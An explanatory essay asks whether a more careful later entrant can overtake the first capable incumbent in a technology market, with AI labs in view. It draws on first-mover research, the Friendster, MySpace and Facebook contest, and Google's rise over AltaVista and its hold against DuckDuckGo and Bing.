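# Can a more careful later entrant displace the first capable incumbent in a technology market?

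## The question and what makes a lead last

First-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gains from entering a new market early. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught almost as a law that a firm that entered first, built market share and locked in customers would leave its rivals spending years catching up. Four decades of research have weakened the case for that advice. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all entered their markets after other firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

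The question matters to people who worry about AI risk, some of whom hope that a developer who takes the dangers seriously can arrive second and still overtake a less cautious leader. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Former OpenAI employees founded it, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The two companies now compete to build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date.

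Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, made the case for competing at the frontier in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that a frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and tell the world what the most powerful models can do. He also thinks that a few months of work by roughly human-level AI systems could amount to millions of person-years of research, some of it on safety. If so, much may depend on who is running those systems then. Critics reply that a safety-focused company fighting to stay at the frontier speeds up the race. Karnofsky called this a thin line to walk, and said he did not know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier company in a few years.

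The hope assumes both that a more careful developer can overtake the leader and that it will still be careful when it does. Older technology markets provide evidence mostly about the first assumption, and that evidence is imperfect because search engines and airliners did not design their own successors. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make a lead reinforce itself in a way that no lead in those markets did.

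### First to try, first to work

Any test of whether first movers win has to define "first." In their 2012 survey, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery, two business scholars central to the field, distinguish being first with a technology, first to sell a product and first to develop the market. The definition determines which firms count as first movers. Apple did not invent the personal computer, and Pampers was not the first disposable diaper, but the firms that came before them faded from view. Lieberman warns in a 2010 encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, that data sources may reach back only as far as the first firm that succeeded.

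A better starting point is the first capable incumbent, meaning the first supplier whose product works well enough for wide use. The capability threshold is the level of performance at which a product becomes useful enough for a market to form around it. A later entrant is a supplier that reaches the market after the first capable incumbent. A win over a firm that never crossed the threshold is weak evidence about AI, where the leader's product already works. Crossing the threshold can depend partly on other firms. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of companies that make tools for printing circuits onto chips. The first to move to a new generation of tools failed when the masks and coatings they needed from other firms were not ready.

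Displacement means passing the incumbent on a stated measure, such as users, revenue or capability, and staying ahead for a stated time. An entrant can lead on one measure and trail on another. In December 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) put OpenAI at 800 million weekly users and Anthropic's Claude at tens of millions. Yet that summer the two companies had given investors figures showing that Anthropic had more revenue from its API, the interface through which businesses build on a model, with $3.1 billion against OpenAI's $2.9 billion. Revenue claims also need checking because young companies often quote a run rate, which projects a full year's revenue from recent sales instead of reporting a year's actual sales.

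The date of the comparison matters as much. In the autumn of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google narrowly beat Claude on some coding tests, but by late November a new Claude model led most leaderboards again. Time is also the natural unit for measuring a gap in capability, as the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

A supplier is more careful than its rivals if it spends more time or money, or gives up more features, to prevent harm through security, testing, privacy or restraint in release. In doing so, it gives up some speed, revenue or performance. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company makes commercial pressure harder on itself "because we have all this safety stuff we do". He also said he thinks Anthropic does more of it than other companies. This is the company's own account and needs to be checked against what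 each company did.

### What keeps a leader ahead

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, identified three sources of advantage: technological leadership, scarce assets the pioneer acquires before its rivals, and buyers' switching costs. Ten years later they added network effects. They distrust claims of first-mover advantage that don't name a mechanism, which seems sensible for AI too.

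Technological leadership often comes from learning by doing. A firm that has made more of a product tends to make it better or more cheaply, and patents or secrecy can keep rivals from using what it has learned. Samsung entered each new generation of memory chips before its rivals, charged high prices while it had few competitors, and invested the profits in the next generation. Such a lead is hard to keep where technology changes quickly, because rivals get more chances to overtake the leader.

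Early entrants can also take scarce inputs such as raw materials or good locations, though Lieberman says in *First mover advantage* that this seldom matters much in practice. A place in customers' minds may be the exception. Researchers in Trondheim, Norway, found that pioneers in discount groceries kept an advantage even though rival chains' stores were essentially alike. Such a reputation makes it harder for a careful entrant to compete, because it may have to persuade people that the familiar product is the more dangerous one.

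A switching cost is the money, time or data a user loses by moving to a rival, as when staff have to retrain, software needs replacing or frequent-flyer points go to waste. The evidence for AI is mixed. In a survey published in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active chatbot users used two or more models, so individuals seem to move easily, although the sample leaned towards the tech-savvy. A business that has built software on a model has more to lose. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls one such loss "learning-based lock-in", in which a company gets better with practice at adapting its current model and would have to start again with another.

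Prices are harder to interpret. OpenRouter is a marketplace where changing models takes little effort, and Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models there gain users quickly and that apps commonly use several at once. Yet between May and September 2025, about 80% of the text that models processed on OpenRouter went through closed models, whose developers keep them private. These cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text), against $0.23 for open models with some 90% of the performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats this as a sign of switching costs. It may equally mean that buyers will pay a lot for the remaining 10% of performance, which is how Kahn describes most corporate customers.

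A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This ties buyers to other people's choices, whereas a switching cost ties them to their own past choices. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain how either can lock customers, or a whole market, into an early choice. Firms know this, so they compete to become that early choice through introductory offers and price wars.

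Customers are less tied to an existing technology when the new one is compatible with it. CBS's original colour television system could not receive black-and-white programmes, and existing sets could not receive its colour ones. It failed largely for that reason, and colour took off only after RCA introduced a system that worked with the sets people already owned.

### What wears a lead down

Pioneers teach buyers what the product is for, build the infrastructure, and learn through expensive trials which designs work. Followers get much of this free. Lieberman and Montgomery cite early studies by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that rivals had copied 60% of such innovations within four years. A careful entrant could in principle spend the savings on taking more care, and it can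 see which harms the leader's product causes before settling its own design.

A change in technology can displace a leader. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer but failed when personal computers arrived, and American Viscose did not see that polyester could replace its rayon. Other leaders see the change but hold back because they have sunk money into the old plant, a better product would reduce sales of their present one, and large organisations are slow to change. Lieberman and Montgomery call this incumbent inertia.

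A leader's protection also depends on whether buyers agree about quality. Where technology improves quickly and most buyers rank the products in the same order, entrants can repeatedly overtake a pioneer. If tastes differ, the market settles into niches, and a leader can keep the one it holds. AI coding looks closer to the first kind of market, since programmers can see whether the code runs. Fradkin finds signs of both patterns in the demand for models, which would leave room for several suppliers.

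### Why a better product can still lose

An example with invented numbers shows how these forces combine. The incumbent's product is worth 10 to a user and the entrant's is worth 12. Having everyone on the same product adds 5 to its value for each user. Switching subtracts 1.

Everyone starts with the incumbent and gets 10 from the product and 5 from its network, for a total of 15. A user who switches alone gets 12 from the better product but loses the network benefit and loses 1 by switching, which leaves 11. If everyone switched together, each would get 12 + 5 − 1 = 16. All users would therefore be better off switching together, but none has a reason to go first.

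| | No harm | Visible harm of 5 from the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 15 | 10 |
| One user moves alone | 11 | 11 |
| Everyone moves | 16 | 16 |

If the incumbent's product then does visible harm that cuts its value by 5, staying is worth only 10, while a user who moves alone gets 11, so users can switch without coordinating.

In general, a user gains by switching alone when the entrant's lead in quality plus the harm from the incumbent exceeds the network value plus the switching cost. Here the entrant leads by 2, and the network value and switching cost total 5 + 1 = 6, so the harm must be greater than 4. Less harm may still be enough if some users leave for other reasons. Suppose the network's 5 points are divided between the two products in proportion to their users. With no harm, the remaining users gain by switching once more than 40% have left. With a harm of 3, that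 threshold falls to 10%.

Care can also work against the entrant. If it lowers the entrant's product from 12 to 10, users get only 14 even if they all switch together, but 15 if they stay. Users then have a reason to switch only if the incumbent does harm.

Lock-in is weaker when people can use both products at once, as most of the chatbot users in *Beyond Benchmarks* did, because they can try the new one without giving up the old network. Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s, with the QWERTY keyboard as a standard example of a market stuck on an early design. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models but adds that rapid progress keeps any of them from becoming stably dominant.

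### Five questions for each case

A careful entrant can win for reasons that have nothing to do with care, and five questions help to tell when that has happened.

*Was the entrant more careful?* Money spent on testing, features withheld and launches delayed are better evidence than a founder's statement, which is not conclusive. So is a comparison with what the incumbent was doing at the same time.

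*Was the careful entrant's product also better?* If so, care may not explain its success. Kahn reports that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed for Claude because they felt it was more secure. He also reports that Claude was winning businesses largely because it did their work better, especially coding. These explanations are hard to separate because a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful.

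*Who bore the harm?* In the example, the person who chooses also suffers the harm. If the 5 points of harm fall on strangers instead, the user still compares 15 with 11 and stays, unless a regulator or court steps in. This matters a good deal for AI because if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have been its customers.

Buyers can't take a harm into account if they can't detect it, even when it hurts them. A crash quickly reveals a defect, but buyers may never learn of a slow leak of private data.

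If the incumbent copies the entrant's precautions and removes the harm, staying with it is worth 15 again and the entrant loses its opportunity. Inertia may prevent this if the hazard is built into a design that the incumbent cannot easily abandon. Anthropic's case is unusual because Karnofsky wants rivals to copy its safety measures, and he sees low cost as an advantage for that reason. His example of a method that was worth its cost is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Each measure the incumbent copies makes its product safer and gives its customers less reason to leave.

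## How Friendster lost its lead to MySpace and Facebook

The lead among social networks in the United States changed hands twice in about six years, even though a site is of little use to people whose friends are all on another one, which should make it hard for later entrants to compete. MySpace had overtaken Friendster by 2005, and Facebook overtook MySpace in 2009. MySpace was looser than Friendster, but parents and the press thought Facebook was safer than MySpace, so the second change is a better test of whether care helped.

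### A leader whose site barely worked

*Social Network Sites* (boyd and Ellison, 2008) identifies SixDegrees as the first recognisable social network. It opened in 1997 and attracted millions of users, but it never became a sustainable business and closed in 2000. Few people yet had many friends online, so new members found little to do once they had accepted their friend requests. Although SixDegrees was first, better engineering alone could not have made it a capable incumbent.

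Friendster, which opened to the public in March 2003, had better timing. Jonathan Abrams, a former Netscape engineer, designed it for dating, on the theory that friends of friends would make better matches than strangers. The company spent nothing on marketing and had three million registered users by the autumn, according to The New York Times' *Wallflower at the Web Party* (2006). Google offered $30 million for it, but Abrams declined and took money from venture capitalists instead.

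Friendster's site could not handle its traffic. Pages took as long as 40 seconds to load, and course notes from autumn 2003 on MIT OpenCourseWare put the wait at 30 seconds to a minute. Most of the trouble came from showing users only the profiles of people within four steps of them (friends of friends of friends of friends), which required Friendster's computers to keep tracing chains of acquaintance. MySpace let anyone view any profile, which was much simpler to run. Kent Lindstrom, an early Friendster employee who later became its president, recalled a board that discussed internet phone calls and advertising deals while "our site didn't work". The company did not fix the slow pages until the summer of 2006.

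Friendster chose the four-step limit because a smaller circle would feel more intimate, as boyd wrote in a paper quoted in Granneman's *Social networking and "friendship"*. The limit kept some strangers away from people's profiles and made users wait longer, but given the company's motive, it isn't a clear example of care slowing a product down.

Friendster also policed its members' profiles. Users had invented profiles, known as Fakesters, for celebrities, fictional characters and institutions, and adding one as a friend let them see more real people's profiles. The company deleted the Fakesters, along with the profiles of some real people who had used joke photographs, and expelled indie-rock bands whose profiles broke its rules. Few people had created Fakesters, but many enjoyed browsing them or used one such as "Brown University" to find people they knew.

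MySpace's founders set out in 2003 to attract users who were annoyed with Friendster. They welcomed the bands, let users redesign their own pages and added features that users asked for. When teenagers began arriving in 2004, MySpace changed its rules to admit minors. Admitting them "hadn't even occurred to me for the legal and safety reasons", Abrams said in the Los Angeles Times' *Friendster founder on the rise and fall* (2009). Because of his caution, Friendster missed out on a group of users who turned out to be very important. In 2005 MySpace drew 22.1 million users a month and Friendster 1.1 million, according to Mental Floss' *Antisocial Media*.

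Abrams thinks the minors were a side issue, and that Friendster lost because MySpace's site "just worked" and his did not. boyd, who had studied Friendster's users since 2003, disagreed. In a 2006 essay excerpted in the Walker Art Center's *Why did MySpace work?*, she argued that bugs did not matter, and that MySpace won by letting users shape its culture while Friendster cracked down on them. Abrams had some reason to prefer his version, since the board had replaced him as chief executive in April 2004 and he blamed his successors for making the technology worse. But Lindstrom and the investor John Doerr also blamed performance. Slow pages can't be the whole explanation, because Friendster was growing fast in the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while Americans were leaving. American users might have tolerated either the delays or the rules alone, but they faced both and could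 switch to another site.

### How departures spread

Friendster's later collapse in Asia left unusually good data because the Internet Archive copied the site's public friend lists, covering 117 million accounts and 2.6 billion links, before it shut down its social network in 2011. In *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013) used this copy to study how easily one person's departure would set off others, and compared Friendster with LiveJournal, Orkut, MySpace and Facebook.

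In one model of why users leave a site, each friend there is worth a fixed amount to a user, and staying has drawbacks, such as the effort of using a clumsy site. Users leave when the drawbacks outweigh the value of their friends. Suppose each friend is worth 2 and the drawbacks amount to 5. A user then needs at least three friends to stay. If a bad redesign raises the drawbacks to 7, a user needs four. Everyone with exactly three friends leaves, and some of their friends then have too few and leave as well. The departures stop when everyone still on the site has at least four friends who are also staying. Network scientists call this group the 4-core. In general, the k-core is what remains after repeatedly removing everyone with fewer than k friends. A user with a hundred friends may still fall outside the 4-core if most of those friends have few friends of their own.

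By this measure Friendster's network was stronger than those of Facebook and LiveJournal, which the researchers counted as successful. Those two sites would have lost 80% of their users once staying required about 10 friends. Friendster and Orkut, which was in decline, would have lost that share only once staying required more than 60. The comparison with Facebook is shaky, because Garcia and colleagues had only a sample of three million Facebook users, and the sampling method may have made that network look more fragile than it was. Their data on LiveJournal were nearly complete, but it was mainly a blogging site, where people with few friends might stay for the writing. Still, the results don't suggest that Friendster failed because its users had too few ties. The researchers conclude that the shape of the network cannot explain its collapse, and they point to bad design decisions as a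 likely cause.

The researchers also simulated Friendster's decline. In 2009 the site changed its interface, had technical problems and faced growing competition from Facebook. The simulation starts with 58 million active users and raises the number of friends a user needs to stay by six a month, which leaves 10 million users by June 2010. The resulting curve closely follows the fall in Google searches for Friendster. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the rate of increase to match the start and end points and had no direct measure of the drawbacks of staying. The simulation shows that a spreading wave of departures could have produced the decline, but not what started the wave.

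Shortly after Friendster reached 22 million accounts, when its popularity in the United States was fading, a larger share of newcomers made only weak connections to the rest of the network, which is also a hint about its earlier losses there. People kept opening accounts, so a count of registered users would have hidden the problem.

When rumours spread that Friendster would start charging, users posted messages on the site urging each other to join MySpace and other rivals, as boyd and Ellison describe. The messages helped them move together, which weakened the network effect. Most of MySpace's teenagers had never used Friendster, so they gave up nothing by choosing MySpace. Nor did the whole network need to move at once. A band and its fans, or the pupils of one school, could change sites on their own, which is also why Friendster could lose users in America while gaining them in the Philippines.

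### Facebook's closed start

Facebook relied on people mostly wanting to reach a few groups they already belonged to. It opened in early 2004 only to people with a Harvard email address. It then admitted other universities on the same terms, followed by high schools in 2005 and the general public in September 2006. By then Friendster was "practically dead", according to Fortune (2015), though that was true only of its American business.

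Opening only to college students helped Facebook as a late entrant. Students needed only their classmates on the site to find it useful, so Facebook could win one campus at a time without first matching MySpace's size. It could also control how fast it grew, which Friendster never managed to do. University email addresses tied accounts to real people, and checking whether two users attend the same college takes far less computing than tracing a chain of four acquaintances. Facebook therefore provided much of the privacy that Friendster's design had offered, while slowing the site much less.

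The research firm comScore counted monthly visitors to MySpace and Facebook. The figures below, in millions, come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook edges its way past MySpace*, The Media Leader's *Facebook Overtakes MySpace* and International Business Times' *More Americans Prefer Facebook Over MySpace*.

| Month | Area | Facebook | MySpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | World | 47.2 | about 109 |
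| May 2008 | World | 123.9 | 114.6 |
| April 2009 | World | 307.1 | 123.3 |
| May 2008 | United States | 35.6 | 73.7 |
| May 2009 | United States | 70.29 | 70.24 |

Facebook passed MySpace in worldwide visitors in May 2008 and had two and a half times as many within a year. In the United States, Facebook caught up by almost doubling its audience, while MySpace's fell by less than 5%. MySpace's network seems to have kept most of its users from leaving, at least until Facebook caught up, but it did not prevent Facebook from signing up other people or MySpace users who kept both accounts.

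### Whether safety helped Facebook

News Corporation bought MySpace in July 2005 for $580 million. Afterward, a series of cases in which adults had sexual contact with minors they met through the site led to legal action and widespread, frightened press coverage. In January 2008 MySpace signed a child-safety agreement with state attorneys general. *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's report, reproduces the agreement. boyd and Ellison thought the panic was exaggerated. They noted that one in seven teenagers had received unwanted sexual solicitations online, but only 9% of these solicitations came from people over 25.

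Facebook's design was more restrictive. Users could not show their full profiles to everyone, and by default only people in the same college or other network could see them. Facebook said in its *New York Attorney General Cuomo Agreement* (2007) that privacy had been "a core tenet" since 2004. It was then settling an investigation by New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, who believed Facebook had deceived the public about how well it protected minors, according to Proskauer's *New York Attorney General Settlement with Facebook Creates New Model* (2007). Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. Students also posted a lot of information that could hurt them. Researchers who examined 4,000 Facebook profiles at Carnegie Mellon University in 2005 warned that home towns and birth dates might let someone work out a student's social security number.

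According to Government Technology, Cuomo predicted that the settlement would give Facebook "a competitive advantage in the marketplace". Any such advantage can't have lasted long, because MySpace signed its own agreement three months later. Facebook then made similar promises, at least on paper, by agreeing to a set of principles with almost the same title, the *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Sites Safety*, which Arizona's attorney general has published.

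For her essay *Viewing American class divisions through Facebook and MySpace* (2007), boyd drew on formal interviews with 90 teenagers in seven states. She found that parents feared Facebook much less than MySpace because its closed networks made it seem safe, although she had seen more half-naked, drink-carrying high school students on Facebook. In *The Not-So-Hidden Politics of Class Online* (2009), she quoted a 16-year-old in Michigan who thought Facebook was safer but could not say why. Companies that choose an AI model because it feels more secure, as some of Salesforce's customers did with Claude, may sometimes be unable to explain why either.

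Teenagers told boyd that they mainly chose the site their friends used. Some preferred Facebook's plain design, and one said that, unlike MySpace, it "doesn't take eight hours to load the page". But boyd thought class and race influenced many of these choices. White, wealthier, suburban and college-bound teenagers were more likely to choose Facebook, and some described MySpace as a place for people beneath them. In the Connected Learning Alliance's *The Rhetoric of MySpace vs. Facebook* (2009), she compared Facebook to a gated suburb, which feels safe largely because "people like me" live there. She warned that her 2007 essay was not an academic study, but later reported that survey data from Eszter Hargittai of Northwestern University showed the same class divide.

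The best evidence that safety had some effect of its own is a regional difference described in the 2007 essay. In much of the Midwest, teenagers heard that MySpace was dangerous before it became popular there, and the college-bound ones quickly went to Facebook. On the coasts and in big cities, MySpace had caught on before the press panic, and many college-bound teenagers stayed because their friends were there. This suggests that a reputation for safety works best on people who have not yet settled on a product. The evidence is weak because the Midwestern teenagers were also hearing that Facebook was the way to make friends at college. A panic in the American press also does not easily explain why Facebook first overtook MySpace through growth abroad.

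Facebook's restrictions probably helped it, but largely because they also made the site useful on a small scale, easier to run and attractive to people who wanted to be at college. It would have been much harder to persuade people to accept a precaution that had none of those benefits.

### Networks sold on privacy

Later challengers tried to win users from Facebook by promising to treat their data more carefully. Four New York University students started Diaspora in 2010 with about $200,000 from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Its users could choose which server held their data, or run their own. The founders handed the project to volunteers in 2012, the year Facebook passed a billion monthly users. Ello, which opened in 2014, promised never to carry advertising or sell personal data. Many people joined that September, when Facebook suspended drag performers for not using their legal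 names, but Ello later became a site for artists and closed in 2023. Friendster's rules about identity had also driven people to a rival. Facebook could survive the same complaint because its pages loaded, most people's friends were still there, and those friends saw no harm serious enough to make them leave.

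## How Google displaced AltaVista and then held off more private search engines

Switching search engines was easier than leaving a social network, where people hesitated to go because their friends were there. Anyone who preferred Google to AltaVista in 1999 could type a different address, whether or not anyone else switched. Google overtook AltaVista, the leading search engine of the 1990s, and has since kept about 90% of the market, even though switching is still easy. DuckDuckGo, which has competed on privacy since 2008, has won about 2% of searches in the United States.

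### How AltaVista became the leader

WebCrawler let people search the full text of web pages from April 1994, but it started with pages from only about 4,000 websites. Infoseek opened the same year and at first charged for searches. AltaVista, which followed in December 1995, was the first to cover enough of the web, quickly enough, for millions of people to use it habitually. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, a minicomputer maker, built it partly to show off the company's hardware. Its crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, fetched many pages at once, and powerful computers searched the resulting index. The site received 300,000 hits on its first day and more than 80 million a day by 1997.

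AltaVista was better at finding pages than at ranking them. Search engines of the time ranked a page mainly by the words on it, including how often the search term appeared. As the web grew, a common word matched thousands of pages, and a website's owner could move a page up the results by repeating the word.

### What PageRank did differently

In 1998, Stanford graduate students Brin and Page described another approach in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Their prototype, Google, indexed at least 24 million pages and used the links between pages as evidence of which ones mattered. Their method, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if it comes from an important page. A page that links to many others divides its influence among them.

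The score of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of those pages, and d is a number usually set at 0.85. Brin and Page pictured someone clicking links at random who sometimes gets bored and jumps to a new page. The 1 − d accounts for those jumps and gives every page a small score of its own.

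Suppose three pages mention malaria. A university's page links to a hospital and to a shop selling mosquito nets. The shop links to the hospital, and the hospital links to the university. All three start with a score of 1. The university has two links, so it passes half its score along each. In the first round the scores become:

- Hospital: 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.425
- University: 0.15 + 0.85 × 1 = 1
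- Shop: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575

The new scores then go back into the formula, and the calculation repeats until they stop changing.

| Page | Linked from | First round | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | University, shop | 1.425 | 1.19 |
| University | Hospital | 1.000 | 1.16 |
| Shop | University | 0.575 | 0.64 |

The university and the shop have one incoming link each, but the university scores nearly twice as much because its link comes from the top page, which links to nothing else. If the shop had written "malaria" fifty times, an engine that counted words might have put it first. Repeating a word is much easier than getting respected sites to link to a page, although people later found ways to cheat at that too.

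Google combined these scores with other clues, such as the wording of the links. By June 2000 it had indexed more than a billion pages and was answering about 18 million queries a day, according to University of Ottawa lecture slides on the paper.

### Why AltaVista's users could leave

AltaVista had almost no network effect and was very easy to leave, so its users could switch to even a modestly better search engine. They could also compare results within a minute by typing the same query into both sites.

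AltaVista's owners made Google look better by comparison. In 1999 they turned a plain search page into a portal with news, shopping and financial information, increased the staff from 80 to over 600, and launched a $120 million marketing campaign. The audience-measurement firm Media Metrix still found AltaVista well ahead in 2000, with 17.7% of internet users against Google's 7%. But Yahoo, a much bigger site, began using Google's results that year, which introduced them to people who had never visited Google. In 2003 the advertising company Overture bought AltaVista for $140 million. Four years earlier, an 83% stake had sold for $2.3 billion, mostly in shares priced during the dot-com boom. By 2009 Google was handling 80% of American queries.

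Google's victory over AltaVista had little to do with care. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) attributes it to a clean interface and excellent results. Vaheesan is unlikely to be biased in Google's favour, since he works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs against the company in its antitrust cases. Google's founders did have one scruple that might count as care. Their 1998 paper warned that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. Google later sold advertisements on its results pages anyway, though it labelled them and kept them apart from the ordinary results.

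### What kept Google ahead

Google might have been as easy to leave as AltaVista, but few people left. The best evidence for why comes from an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020. Judge Amit Mehta found in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. He also found that skilled engineers, steady innovation and shrewd decisions had given Google the best search engine in the industry.

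Google's lead came partly from learning from queries. When many people skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third one up. Any large search engine soon gets enough clicks to learn from common queries, but learning from rare ones requires far more traffic. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. The court found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years. This is an unusual form of learning by doing because the information comes from customers. It works much like a network effect, even though users never deal with one another.

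Those users also attracted advertisers. Google's search advertising brought in more than $146 billion in 2021, while Bing's brought in less than $12 billion the following year. Google spent part of that income to be the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. It paid $26.3 billion for this in 2021, nearly four times all its other search costs combined. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

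About half of American queries went through defaults covered by these contracts, and another 20% came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had installed themselves. In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its queries on Apple devices if it lost its default position there. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80% of searches, compared with about 6% of the whole American market. Some Edge users may have chosen the browser because they like Microsoft's products, but the court thought that loyalty could not explain such a large difference.

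Google also studied the effect of making its search results significantly worse and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. That finding would have been hard to imagine in AltaVista's day, when most people typed in a search engine's address. People could still switch search engines that way, but most now searched from a box that was already on the screen.

### What the courts changed

Mehta issued his remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began, according to the timeline in aicounsel's *USA v. GOOGLE (Decision-Opinion)*. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for default placement, but banned exclusive deals. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He later limited default contracts to one year. He reasoned in part that AI chatbots had started to give Google competition that traditional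 search engines never had, and that phone and browser makers would suffer if the payments stopped.

Both sides appealed. Google argues that it won by competing on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want to keep the verdict but overturn the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states complain that Google remains free to buy future defaults with "the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

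European regulators are also trying to share out Google's data advantage. From January 2027, rival search engines can license Google's European search data if they pass external audits. DuckDuckGo objects that nobody outside Google will audit the costs and filtering that Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

### DuckDuckGo's promise

Gabriel Weinberg started DuckDuckGo in 2008, and privacy soon became its main selling point. The company promises not to save search histories or build profiles of its users. It chooses advertisements based on the words in the current search, so someone who looks up running shoes sees shoe advertisements during that search, but DuckDuckGo does not use the search to target them on other websites.

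DuckDuckGo's privacy promise is real care by the test of features and money forgone, because the company gives up much of the information about past searches that Google has used to improve its results and target advertisements. But in 2022 a security researcher found that DuckDuckGo's separate web browser blocked many companies' trackers on other websites while letting some of Microsoft's through. DuckDuckGo gets many of its search results from Microsoft's Bing, and its contract with Microsoft had restricted what it could block. After an outcry, DuckDuckGo renegotiated and began blocking more of Microsoft's trackers. A small entrant that relies on a larger company's technology may not be free to be as careful as it wants.

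DuckDuckGo first reached 100 million searches in a day in January 2021, when it had about 2% of the American market. In 2025 its share was still near 2% in the United States and under 1% worldwide. It has survived as a business for well over a decade, but it never came close to displacing Google.

DuckDuckGo also struggled to become a default search engine. Apple discussed using it for private browsing in Safari but did not go ahead, which Weinberg blamed on Apple's contract with Google. John Giannandrea, an Apple executive who had run search at Google, testified that he doubted DuckDuckGo's privacy claims because it relied on Bing. Google can still reach people who have chosen a rival. In October 2026 DuckDuckGo complained that a software update had added a Google search bar to the home screens of Samsung phones, including those of people who used another search engine. *DuckDuckGo pointe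 les dark pattern de Google sur Samsung One UI* (Belfiore, 2026) notes that owners could remove the bar.

### Why people who value privacy rarely switch

In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 79% of American adults said they were concerned about how companies used their data. If even a tenth of them had switched to DuckDuckGo, its share would have been several times larger. Researchers call this difference between what people say and what they do the privacy paradox.

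Some of the concern people express about privacy is probably shallow. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker offered some students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology free pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students more willing to give real addresses, including those who had said they cared about privacy, and the effect was about as large for them. The study does not show that nobody values privacy, because the addresses belonged to other people and a student might reasonably have thought that sharing them would have little effect.

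A person who searches for a medical symptom on Google gets a useful answer at once. Any harm from the record of that search is uncertain, may come years later, and may be impossible to trace back to Google. Most users therefore act as if the harm were close to zero, whether or not it is.

Inattention and unfamiliarity with rivals also help Google keep its users. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment with American desktop users. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Many users whose default the researchers changed to Bing never changed it back. A menu of choices therefore does little for an unfamiliar rival, because most people pick the name they know, but using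 the rival can change their minds. The experiment did not test DuckDuckGo, which is even less familiar and would presumably face the same problem.

Neeva, a search engine founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, carried no advertisements, unlike DuckDuckGo, and offered a paid subscription. It closed its consumer service in 2023. Its founders said that persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine.

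DuckDuckGo's recent gains owe more to annoyance with Google's AI features than to privacy. Installations rose after Google put more AI into its search page in May 2026, and Sobotka (2026), in *Google tlačí AI do vyhledávání, instalace DuckDuck Go díky tomu rostou*, links the rise to users' dislike of those changes. People could see an unwanted AI answer every time they searched, whereas their stored search history was out of sight. Installations don't show how many new users stayed.

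### Bing had the money

Microsoft launched Bing in 2009 to replace its earlier search engines. The company estimates that it has spent close to $100 billion on search over two decades. It never made greater care its main selling point. The court found that Bing's results were comparable to Google's on desktop computers but worse on mobile phones.

DuckDuckGo takes many of its results from Bing, so the two differ less in quality than most competitors do. Bing has Microsoft's money and is the default on Windows computers, and it gets about 6% of American searches. DuckDuckGo has a stronger privacy promise but is the default in few places, and it gets about 2%. Being the default seems to have helped more than being careful, but neither search engine came close to displacing Google. Bing's failure also makes it hard to blame DuckDuckGo's small share on the disadvantages of being careful, because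 Bing did not have those disadvantages and could spend far more, yet it also remained a distant second.

### What AI chatbots have done to Google's lead

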